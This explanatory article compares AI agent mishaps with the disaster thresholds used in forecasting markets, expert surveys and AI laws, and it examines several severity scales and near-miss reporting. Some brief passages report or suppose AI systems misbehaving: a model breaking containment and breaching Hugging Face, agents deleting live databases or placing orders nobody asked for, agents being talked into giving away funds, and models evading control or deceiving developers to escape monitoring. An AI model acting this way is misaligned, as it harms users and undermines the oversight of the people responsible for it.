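# Severity scales for comparing AI agent mishaps with forecast disaster thresholds

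## Agent mishaps and the disaster thresholds they are compared with

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, takes actions instead of only producing text for a person to use. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, click through websites, send messages, make payments or log in to accounts. A person gives it a goal, and it chooses many of the steps itself.

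Sometimes this goes wrong. An agent mishap is an event in which such a system causes, or nearly causes, a loss that its user did not want. Five kinds recur:

- Lost files: the agent deletes or overwrites documents, photos or source code while tidying or moving them.
- Deleted databases: a coding agent with access to a company's live systems runs a command that erases its records.
- Stray purchases: the user wants a price comparison and the agent places an order.
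- Drained wallets: an agent that controls cryptocurrency sends it to the wrong address, or a stranger talks the agent into handing it over.
- Break-ins: the agent gets into computers that belong to someone else. A case from July 2026 appears in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026): an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

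A disaster threshold is the number of deaths, sum of money or breadth of effect at which a forecast question or a law treats an event involving AI as a disaster. A common threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion. Most of the people who wrote these thresholds seem to have had crashes, cyberattacks, weapons or runaway systems in mind, not mishaps like a deleted database. Comparing today's agent mishaps with the thresholds is still useful because it shows how far the mishaps fall short, and because forecasters give some of the thresholds high odds of being met within a few years. The comparison requires a severity scale, which is a rule that assigns an event a level or a number according to how bad it was.

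### Gaps, ranks and hazards

The sums involved run from a few dollars to hundreds of billions, so it helps to think in factors of ten. An order of magnitude is one such factor. A loss of $1 million lies three orders of magnitude below $1 billion, because a thousand losses of that size make a billion and a thousand is 10 × 10 × 10. The gap to threshold puts this in a formula:

gap = log10(threshold / loss)

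Against a $1 billion threshold, a loss of $100 million has a gap of 1, a loss of $1 million has a gap of 3, and a loss of $250,000 has a gap of log10(4,000), or about 3.6. A gap of 0 means that the loss has reached the threshold. Misestimating a loss by a factor of two changes the gap by only 0.3. The formula divides the threshold by the harm, so an incident that killed nobody has no finite gap to a threshold of 100 deaths.

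Dollars and deaths are measured scales, so losses can be added or divided, and one can be called ten times another. Other scales only rank events. Seismologists use both kinds. They calculate moment magnitude from properties of the fault that slipped, but they assign Mercalli intensity, from I to XII, according to what people felt and which buildings fell, so an VIII can't be called twice a IV. A five-level harm scale also only ranks events. The distance from level 2 to level 3 need not equal the distance from 3 to 4, so averages and gaps computed from levels mean little.

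An incident is an event that caused harm. A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm, such as an agent having the password to a live database but not having used it. A near miss is an event that did little harm but could have done much more if one circumstance had been different, such as an agent deleting a database that could be restored only because the backup worked. Anyone designing a severity scale has to decide whether to score a near miss by the harm it did or the harm it could have done.

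The money lost in a mishap can be measured in three ways. The realised loss is the harm that occurred. The paper loss is the value of the missing assets at quoted prices, whether or not anyone could have sold them at those prices. The net loss is the realised loss minus the value of any recovered data, returned funds and refunds. Suppose an agent sends away tokens with a quoted value of $1 million that would have fetched $200,000 on the open market, and the recipient later returns half of them. The paper loss is $1 million, the realised loss is $200,000 and the net loss is $100,000. The gap to a $1 billion threshold is then 3.0, 3.7 or 4.0 orders of magnitude, depending on which figure is used.

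Attribution is the share of a loss assigned to the agent rather than to the user, the surrounding software or an attacker. A correlated failure occurs when the same fault affects many users at once because they run the same model or tool, which can turn many small mishaps into one large event.

### Thresholds that forecasters use

The threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion was in use by August 2021, when a LessWrong user posted *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* to get help with a draft forecasting question about "an event precipitated by AI". One commenter raised MCAS, the flight-control software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The commenter did not think MCAS was AI, but worried about a future system like it, in which a weak AI component performs reasonably well inside a badly designed whole. They wanted the question to separate that case from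 one in which the AI itself proved untrustworthy.

Metaculus, a website that collects and averages its users' forecasts, uses nearly the same sentence with one word added. Its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires at least 100 deaths and/or at least $1 billion of economic damage in 2021 dollars. A companion question has the same wording but requires 1,000 deaths and/or $200 billion. Here, "lower line" and "higher line" refer to these two thresholds.

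Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money. The rules of its *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* use the same numbers as the lower Metaculus line but convert deaths into damage at $10 million each. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning and computer security, published about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, November 2024). Half of them ask for a range that the forecaster is 90% sure will contain the answer. One of the questions became Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, where bettors estimate a number X such that an AI system causes X thousand deaths, or X billion dollars of damage, within three days.

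Two surveys of experts set much higher dollar thresholds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports asking its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (forecasters with strong track records) about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. According to Axios, they defined a "catastrophic outcome" as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial loss, with a further qualitative condition about civilisation as a whole.

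Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* is limited to agents, defined as language models or similar AIs that can execute commands or code. The company must be worth over $10 billion beforehand, and it must suffer more than $1 billion in damage, go bankrupt, or lose half its market value. The creator's example is a customer-service agent that permanently deletes an important database. A forecasting exercise at Stanford (2025) also used the $1 billion figure, for harm caused before 2030 by an autonomous AI without deliberate human guidance. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has a lower threshold of $100 million.

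### Thresholds in law

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the first American statute with such a line, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which California enacted on 29 September 2025. It covers frontier models, meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Legislators defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The incident must also be of one of these types:

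- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed an amendment to it, which became law on 27 March 2026 according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amendment as the final version, in force from 1 January 2027. The amended text repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

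The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion set the size of the risk that developers must assess and manage. For events that have already happened, California and New York use a separate term, "critical safety incident", with a far lower threshold. It covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury. Under certain conditions, it also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

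The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical threshold. Article 3(49), as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death therefore qualifies, but the Act leaves open how much money makes harm to property "serious", so the distance between a purely financial mishap and the EU threshold can't be calculated.

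The last column below divides each threshold's money by its number of people.

| Threshold | People | Money | Period | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, lower line | 100 deaths | $1 billion (2021 dollars) | before 2032 | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher line | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion (2021 dollars) | before 2032 | $200 million |
| Manifold, $1 billion market | each death counts as $10 million | $1 billion in total | separate odds for each year to 2030 | $10 million |
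| Manifold, Carlini's question | X thousand deaths | X billion dollars | any three days, by 2027 | $1 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths | $100 billion | by the end of 2050 | $2 billion |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | over 1 million deaths | over $100 billion | 2025–2030 | $100,000 |
| California SB 53 | over 50 dead or seriously injured | over $1 billion of property | no end date | $20 million |
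| New York RAISE Act | over 50 dead or seriously injured | over $1 billion of property | from 1 January 2027 | $20 million |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | one death or serious harm to health | no figure | no end date | none |

### What makes an event count

Each threshold combines numbers with conditions on what kind of event qualifies, and these conditions differ enough that the same loss can count under one threshold but not another. In an invented case, a coding agent at a large hospital company, running on a frontier model, erases patient records in one night. Nobody dies, but rebuilding the records costs $1.2 billion. An engineer had switched off the prompts that would have asked a person to confirm each deletion.

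This mishap would probably not count on Metaculus, because switching off the confirmation prompts looks like negligence. The fine print for both thresholds requires that an AI system behave unexpectedly, and it excludes disasters that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI.

The mishap would probably qualify under Manifold's $1 billion market. A bettor asked about people who never checked on an AI although their contract said they should, and the market's creator replied that this "sounds as a clear YES", provided that the AI is sufficiently general and its actions were unintended. A disaster can still count if a human told the AI to cause it, as long as the AI did the planning. The market excludes disasters caused by ordinary software bugs or by simple single-purpose models such as speech recognition.

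Carlini attributes harm to whoever is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that falls down, the AI caused the collapse, unless an engineer who knows the system is fallible reviewed and approved the design, in which case the engineer did. Nobody approved the deletion, so the hospital case probably counts under this test. It would also count on the agent market if the company were valuable enough, because that market requires the agent to take the damaging action itself. The same $1.2 billion in damage would not qualify if the agent had written a faulty script that an employee then approved and ran.

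Under the American statutes, an accidental deletion would fall outside "catastrophic risk" even if it caused a loss of more than $1 billion, unless the agent had evaded its user's control, for instance by working around an order to stop. The loss would be large enough, and "materially contribute" is a weaker test of attribution than "primary cause". But the deletion would not be help with a weapon, and it would be hard to call it a cyberattack or a theft. The European rules on property damage set no figure and would be much easier to meet.

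Human review also makes it hard to decide whether an AI caused a real incident. One commenter on the $1 billion market suggested that the threshold might already have been met if ChatGPT or something similar had written the bug behind the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty security update crashed Windows computers around the world. The market's creator hesitated to blame an AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted. Since humans approve much of agents' work, excluding human-reviewed work may rule out more mishaps than the dollar threshold does. If a year had only borderline events, the creator planned to resolve the market as N/A, which returns bettors' stakes.

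The thresholds also differ in whether losses from several incidents can be added together. The $1 billion market excludes cumulative damage, and both American statutes refer to a single incident. Carlini's question instead allows losses from different accidents to be added within a three-day window, and he gives the total of at-fault deaths from self-driving cars as an example. A separate Manifold market about 1,000 deaths blamed on AI by 2035 lets deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars accumulate over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. A correlated failure that wiped ten thousand small databases in an afternoon would fit Carlini's window, but whether it is one incident or ten thousand under the single-incident rules is a matter of judgement.

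The thresholds also differ in which financial losses they count. The $1 billion market excludes most stock-market losses, including a fall in share price caused by something a company's chatbot said and a temporary crash that soon recovers. New York's legislators likewise wrote that loss of equity value is not property damage. In the agent market, however, a 50% fall in the company's market value is enough by itself. The $100 million market also counts harm from market disruption, though an AI wrote that market's description and the wording may not reflect much thought. For a listed company, the choice can change the measured loss by several orders of magnitude, because a mishap that costs $1 million to repair can easily cut its market value by $1 billion for a week.

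Some thresholds also depend on the AI's conduct. One series of markets, which includes Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, counts only deaths. In these markets, the AI must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or a case of poor judgement. An AI that correctly follows an authorised order is exempt. The $100 million market resolves No if the system operated as designed, however harmful the result.

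### How likely forecasters think these events are

| Event | Probability | Date of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, lower line, before 2032 | 80% | about October 2025 |
| Metaculus, higher line, before 2032 | 40% | about October 2025 |
| Manifold, $1 billion market, by end of 2026 | 25% | 30 October 2025 |
| Manifold, $1 billion market, by end of 2030 | 71% | 30 October 2025 |
| Manifold, Carlini's question, X of 1 or more | 15% | 16 December 2025 |
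| Manifold, agent damage to a major company in 2026 | 21% | 19 April 2026 |
| Manifold, loss of control costing over $100 million in 2026 | 25% | 9 May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, by end of 2050 | 62% experts, 70% superforecasters, 35% public | 19 May to 10 June 2026 |

The Metaculus forecasts have risen. The forecast for the lower threshold was previously 75%, from 135 forecasters, with a mean of 64%, so a minority of much lower forecasts was pulling the average down. The forecast for the higher threshold was 25% in October 2024, when the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) cited it. The newer figures appear in Metaculus's list of forecasts related to an older question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. It resolved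 No, and the community's final forecast was 1%.

The recorded forecast for the higher line rose from 25% to 40% while its number of forecasters went from 36 to 41. A few people can move a forecast that far, so the rise is weak evidence that informed opinion changed. Both values predate the break-in at Hugging Face by about nine months. Taken at face value, 80% and 40% imply a 40% chance that an event crosses the lower line but nothing crosses the higher one. If an event crosses the lower line before 2032, there is an even chance that one also crosses the higher line, which requires ten times the deaths or 200 times the money. That is a very heavy tail, which is some reason to doubt the forecasts.

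Manifold's $1 billion market, with almost the same numbers and an October 2025 date, gave a 71% chance of an event by the end of 2030, close to Metaculus's 80% one year later. The agreement is mildly reassuring, even though the two sets of conditions differ in ways that push the probabilities in different directions. The same Manifold market's odds of an event by the end of 2026 fell from 34% in July 2025 to 25% by the end of October, as months passed without one.

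The other markets are more thinly traded. Seven people had bet on the agent market and three on Carlini's question. Bettors on Carlini's question put 64% on less than a tenth of a unit (under 100 deaths and $100 million), but the displayed average was 142 units (142,000 deaths or $142 billion) because a 5% chance of more than 100 units dominates the calculation. Probabilities in thinly traded markets can also be inconsistent. In early 2025, Manifold's bettors gave a 55% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 and 56% to one that kills at least 10,000, although the larger disaster cannot be more likely.

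The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the newest and most carefully run of these forecasts, but its results are hard to reconcile with Metaculus's. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the event, if it happens at all, comes by 2035, and one in four that it comes by 2031. Multiplying by the experts' 62% chance that it happens at all gives about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though multiplying medians is only a rough method. The institute's death threshold is half the lower Metaculus threshold, and its rules also count deliberate misuse. Those two differences should make its odds higher. The discrepancy must come from the institute's dollar threshold for damage, which is a hundred times larger, or from who made the forecasts, and the two effects can't be separated using the published numbers.

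The forecasts of the 272 experts pose a similar puzzle. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, and if they overlapped completely, the minimum would fall to 10%. But the experts were judging a threshold of more than a million deaths or the same $100 billion, which is harder to reach than the institute's, so a combined chance much above 15% would mean that the two panels disagree.

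### Dollars per death

The last column of the first table makes little sense as a set of prices, because a death would be worth $100,000 in one row and $2 billion in another, a ratio of 20,000 (4.3 orders of magnitude). American regulators value a statistical life at somewhat more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, which is close to Manifold's rate and to the one implied by the lower Metaculus line.

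Only Manifold's figure is actually a price. Write D for the number of deaths and L for the dollars lost. On the $1 billion market an event counts if

$10 million × D + L ≥ $1 billion

so deaths and dollars trade off against each other. The other thresholds have the form "D is at least this, and/or L is at least that". Here nothing trades off. Each half is a separate tripwire, and an event that comes close to both without touching either does not count. An accident with 60 deaths and $500 million of damage shows the difference. On Manifold it scores $600 million plus $500 million, or $1.1 billion, and qualifies. On the lower Metaculus line it fails both tests. It passes the people test in the California and New York statutes, if it is of the right type, and the institute's death test as well.

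People who set a threshold of deaths or dollars need not believe that the two amounts are equally bad. They may have picked each number because it was round, because it marks the point where an event becomes national news, or because they wanted a threshold for each kind of disaster that would not be met too often. For example, a California State Assembly analysis of what appears to be an earlier version of California's bill gives the threshold as more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50 people or the same $1 billion. The implied value per person doubled from $10 million to $20 million, but there is no sign that anyone had revalued a life. The statute also counts serious injuries alongside deaths, so this value is not strictly per death.

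The ratio between the death and damage thresholds indicates which one an event is likely to reach first. At $10 million per death, the million deaths in the survey of 272 experts are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the survey's alternative threshold of $100 billion in damage. Almost any event that killed a million people would pass $100 billion in damage long before the millionth death, so in practice this is a damage threshold. The damage threshold in Carlini's question is also easier to reach than the death threshold, by a factor of ten. For the higher Metaculus line, the death threshold is easier to reach, because 1,000 deaths are equivalent to $10 billion and the damage threshold is twenty times that. The damage threshold for the Forecasting Research Institute's event is 200 times the equivalent of its 50 deaths, so the question is mostly whether 50 people would die.

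Agents that write code and hold money mostly cause data and financial damage, so the dollar figure is usually the part of a threshold that matters for them. A purely financial mishap of $2 billion would cross the lower Metaculus threshold (if it met that question's conditions), Manifold's $1 billion threshold and Carlini's X of 1. It would be one-fiftieth of the institute's dollar threshold and one-hundredth of the higher Metaculus one. The forecasts also do not give separate probabilities for deaths and financial losses. The institute's panel most often expected its event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, then from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Several of these routes could kill 50 people while costing far less than $100 billion. Metaculus's 80% covers 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses from any kind of malfunction that counts.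 The probability of a billion-dollar loss caused by an agent must be lower, but forecasters did not have to estimate it separately.

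## Counting what was lost in money and lives

The simplest severity scale counts only deaths and money. If an agent deletes a company's database and the company spends $100,000 rebuilding it, the event rates as a $100,000 loss. The rating is the same whether the agent reported the deletion or hid it, and no matter how close the company came to ruin.

The main argument for a scale based on money and lives lost is that outsiders can check it. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is harm that someone can observe and verify, such as a death, a repair bill or an emptied account. CSET expects records of tangible harm to be more consistent and less noisy than records of intangible harm. The framework also distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may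 occur, so an analyst can count losses without estimating near misses.

Ratings of real incidents give this argument some support. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) used a language model to rate the harm in every incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI going wrong. In spot checks, the model and a human disagreed more often about qualitative harms, where the rating depends on how a report is worded, than about harms with a quantity to look up.

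A scale of realised loss also measures size in the same units that forecast questions use. Deciding whether an event crossed Metaculus's lower threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion requires a death toll or a damage estimate, and how much worse the event could have been doesn't matter. Most questions also set conditions about the cause, which a count of losses can't settle.

The same units also work for events that don't involve AI. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty order-routing software, which flooded the stock market with orders that no customer had placed. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software was an ordinary program, but the failure looks a lot like an agent mishap because a system with access to money acted quickly and wrongly before anyone stopped it. Knight's loss was more than 460 times that of an agent that loses $1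 million.

### Measuring the distance to a threshold

The gap between a loss and a threshold is log10(threshold / loss), so the $100,000 database has a gap of 4 to a threshold of $1 billion. Ten raised to the power of the gap is the number of such losses that would add up to the threshold, here 10,000 deleted databases. A loss larger than the threshold has a negative gap, so a $10 billion loss has a gap of −1.

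Metaculus uses 2021 dollars. American prices have risen by roughly a fifth since then, but adjusting for that changes the gap by less than 0.1.

However, equal steps in the gap represent very unequal amounts of money. Going from a gap of 4 to a gap of 3 adds $900,000 to the loss, while going from 1 to 0 adds $900 million. If the gap for the year's worst incident shrank by one each year, a chart of the gaps would show a straight line even though those losses were growing tenfold every year.

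### The five-level scale

Many incident reports give no figure precise enough to calculate a gap, so people who rate large numbers of incidents sort them into bands. CSET left severity to later versions of its framework, and Mylius added a scale with five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of ten kinds of harm based on CSET's list. The scale uses numbers for harms that can be counted.

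MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses this scale to rate single incidents. It now covers thirteen kinds of harm, including three that MIT added: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's grasp of what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, used an adapted version to ask how much harm each of 24 risks would do over five years. The table gives the survey's bands for people and money, with the money bands shown as their gap to $1 billion.

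| Level | People | Financial loss | Gap to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | no injuries or minor ones | under $10,000 | more than 5 |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | 5 to 3 |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | 3 to 1 |
| 4 Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | 1 to −1 |
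| 5 Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | −2 or lower |

No level covers a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The first draft had no gap, because "catastrophic" began at $10 billion. Six experts then tested the survey, thinking aloud as they filled it in, and found that threshold too low compared with the other levels. Estimates of yearly damage from cybercrime, for example, already exceed $10 billion. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the gap, because a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring without adding much precision. Experts who expected a $50 billion loss therefore had to round it down to "severe" or up to "catastrophic", and nobody knows which most of them chose.

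The cybercrime argument concerns a year's damage from thousands of separate crimes, so it is better suited to a survey about a risk's total harm over five years than to rating a single incident. The researchers changed the limit for their own survey, so the tracker may still use the lower one.

In the column for people, "severe" has no stated minimum number of deaths, though the level below implies 100. "Severe" extends to 1 million deaths, a 10,000-fold range, while covering only a 100-fold range of money. As a result, the implied price of a life changes. One death corresponds to $1 million at the bottom of "substantial" and of "severe", but to $100,000 at the bottom of "catastrophic". Under the first draft, the "catastrophic" figure would have been $10,000.

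The money bands are poorly placed for comparison with disaster thresholds. A threshold of $1 billion is the midpoint of the "severe" band on a logarithmic scale, so a $150 million loss and a $9 billion loss get the same rating, although only the second exceeds the threshold. The threshold of 100 deaths fits better, because the "severe" band begins at that number.

### The six Harm Severity Levels

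Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems. Assessors imagine ways a system could do harm and give each scenario a likelihood and one of six Harm Severity Levels, HSL-1 to HSL-6. The levels are defined by ranges of deaths and dollar losses, so assessors can also use them to rate events that have already happened.

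The limits come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on. Level n ends at the product of n consecutive Fibonacci numbers, starting with the eighth, 21. In deaths:

- HSL-1 ends at 21.
- HSL-2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714.
- HSL-3 ends at 714 × 55 = 39,270.
- HSL-4 ends at 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030.
- HSL-5 ends at 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320.

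The rounded boundaries between levels are 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. Each level spans a wider range than the one below, from about 35-fold for HSL-2 to about 140-fold for HSL-5. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted the levels to widen because harm from AI can cascade through a society to very different scales.

The researchers chose the formula's starting number so that the levels would end at practical values, and they didn't derive the formula from accident data. Small changes to the starting number move the levels a lot. If they had started one number earlier, at 13, the first four levels would have ended at 13, 273, 9,282 and 510,510 deaths, and the top of HSL-4 would be about a seventh as high.

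They then translated the deaths into equivalent amounts of other harm.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | $10 million | a bad multi-car crash, a $20 million theft |
| HSL-2 Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | $10 million | a plane crash, a $500 million scam |
| HSL-3 Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | $10 million | the 9/11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
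| HSL-4 Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | $1 million | the Iraq War, Brexit |
| HSL-5 Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | $10 million | the Second World War |
| HSL-6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | $800,000 | a third world war |

The $40 billion for HSL-4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion. The higher figure would restore the rate of $10 million per death and would fit Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and is listed as an example of HSL-3. The table's unemployment row has a clearer error: HSL-4 requires 12 million people out of work for a year, but HSL-5 requires only 15,000. At the lower levels, about 300 such people equal one death, and at that rate HSL-5 would require about a billion. The $400 trillion for HSL-6 is also below the rate of $10 million per death, but this may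 be deliberate, since 500 million deaths at that rate would come to $5 quadrillion, around ten times what all the world's households own.

With a constant dollar value per death, both forms of the lower Metaculus threshold, 100 deaths and $1 billion, rate as HSL-2. The five-level scale does not have this consistency.

A serious drawback of the Harm Severity Levels for agent mishaps is that they start at one death or $10 million. A purely financial loss more than two orders of magnitude below the $1 billion line gets no level, so the $100,000 database loss falls below the scale. The two scales also define "severe" differently, with Mylius's successors starting it at about 100 deaths or $100 million and Wisakanto and colleagues at 700 deaths or $7 billion.

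### Cyberattacks and outages

Insurers already rate computer disasters by realised loss. In the United Kingdom, the industry set up the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that began publishing ratings in 2025. Its expert committee rates large cyber events from category 1 to 5, much as forecasters rate hurricanes, based on the total cost to British organisations and the share of them affected.

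The committee rated the April 2025 attacks on two retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, as one Category 2 event costing £270 million to £440 million. It combined them because they came close together, used similar methods and appeared to come from the same attackers. Forecast questions that require a single incident need a rule for when to count attacks as one, and most do not have one. The shutdown of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover later that year was a Category 3 event. The centre estimated that it cost about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of the cost came from lost production at the company and its suppliers.

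For the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, the insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. This figure and the two British ones are model estimates. Knight Capital could read its loss from its trading accounts, but nobody has added up the recorded losses from an outage that hit thousands of firms. A realised loss is therefore easy to check when one company loses cash, and much harder to check when the loss comes from disruption. Stolen cryptocurrency is also hard to count because the paper loss can be far above the net loss.

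| Event | Loss | Gap to $1 billion | Five-level scale, by money | Harm Severity Level, by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented database deletion | $100,000 | 4.0 | minor | none |
| Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, 2025 | about $360–590 million | 0.4 to 0.2 | severe | HSL-2 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $460 million | 0.3 | severe | HSL-2 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | about $2.5 billion | −0.4 | severe | HSL-2 |
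| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | −0.7 | severe | HSL-2 |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $125 billion | −2.1 | catastrophic | HSL-3 if HSL-4 starts at $400 billion |

The four events in the middle have the same level on both scales, although two of them cost less than $1 billion and two cost more. To know how close a mishap came to a threshold, readers need the loss itself, or at least a range.

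### How far to trust the levels

Events at the same level can differ in harm. Mylius claims no equivalence between categories and says the levels only rank events within each one. The Delphi survey similarly warns that authoritarian lock-in, which it classes as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The pairings at its lower levels are odder. A leak of identifiable data about up to 1 million people is "substantial", the same level as 1 to 99 casualties. "Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" are "minor", the same level as a loss of $10,000.

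Even so, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told the experts to use the highest level whenever several kinds of harm were possible. This only makes sense if the levels are comparable across kinds of harm. Hurricane Katrina killed between 1,400 and 1,800 people, a "severe" death toll, but its damage makes it "catastrophic" overall. A disaster that killed 900,000 people and cost $9 billion would rate one level lower than Katrina.

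The ratings are also uncertain. Mylius's tool calls a language model twice for each incident, first to summarise the reports and list the harms, then to rate them. In the second call the model receives only the list, because commentary in the original reports had been skewing its ratings. His spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents might still have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off, sometimes because the reports were thin or contradictory.

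One point on the money scale is typically a factor of 100, so a one-point error changes the gap by about two orders of magnitude. A two-point error changes it by about four, which is the entire gap between the $100,000 database and $1 billion. Money scores should be more reliable than the 20% figure suggests, because the disagreements were concentrated in the qualitative categories.

That figure dates from April 2025, and the tool has changed since. MIT now reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The article with the details has not yet been published, and the claim is hard to interpret without it because two experts may not agree very often. Better ratings also would not fix gaps in the underlying data. People submit reports to the database voluntarily, so a company that quietly restores its files may never appear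 in it. The tracker also rates an incident "negligible" for any kind of harm that was not reported, so unknown losses and tiny ones get the same rating.

Averaging the levels causes a different error. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. On the money scale, 3.5 corresponds to $100 million, the boundary between "substantial" and "severe". But if every catastrophic outcome cost at least $100 billion, the expected loss would be at least $21.5 billion. The average level would understate that loss by a factor of more than 200, because each step up the scale adds one point regardless of how many dollars it represents.

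Counting only realised losses has a further limit that better measurement can't remove, which is luck. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, breaks the expected loss from one use of a system into three factors, following earlier work by Srivastava and Sah:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H given F) × average S given F and H

F is a failure, H is harm that gets past the safeguards, and S is the size of that harm, in dollars or in another unit such as hours of outage. The formula is not presented as a validated way to forecast losses or as a claim that every harm has a price.

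Suppose that a coding agent deletes a live database in one of every 10,000 sessions, that the backups fail one time in 20, and that rebuilding the data then costs $2 million. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $10 a session. The agent does the same thing in every deletion, but the realised loss is close to nothing if the backup works and $2 million if it fails. The $2 million loss is 2.7 orders of magnitude below the $1 billion line.

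## Rating the act and what it could have caused

The main reason to rate what an agent did and what it nearly caused is that the actual loss depends partly on luck, such as whether a backup works.

Near misses also carry more information than losses, because there are more of them. The invented coding agent described earlier deletes a live database once in 10,000 sessions, and the backups fail one time in 20. Over a million sessions, it deletes about 100 databases, and about five of those deletions cause a loss. If its developer ships a fix that halves the deletions, they fall from about 100 to about 50, which would almost never happen by chance. Losses fall from about five to two or three, which could easily happen without a fix.

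Waiting for losses can also mean acting too late. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out when one government should alert others to an AI incident. It warns that rules requiring confirmed harm may miss the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) until severe damage has spread. A developer that detects the theft still can't see what the thief does with the weights.

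Older industries already collect reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine of these industries in the United States, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pharmaceuticals. Its working definition of an incident covers near misses as well as harm, in line with the safety science literature. The Federal Aviation Administration alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and others. This is good evidence that people who manage dangerous machinery value near-miss reports, but weaker evidence that they learned more from near misses than from accidents.

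Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require near-miss reports. California and New York come closest, because developers there must sometimes report a model that deceived them even if nobody was hurt.

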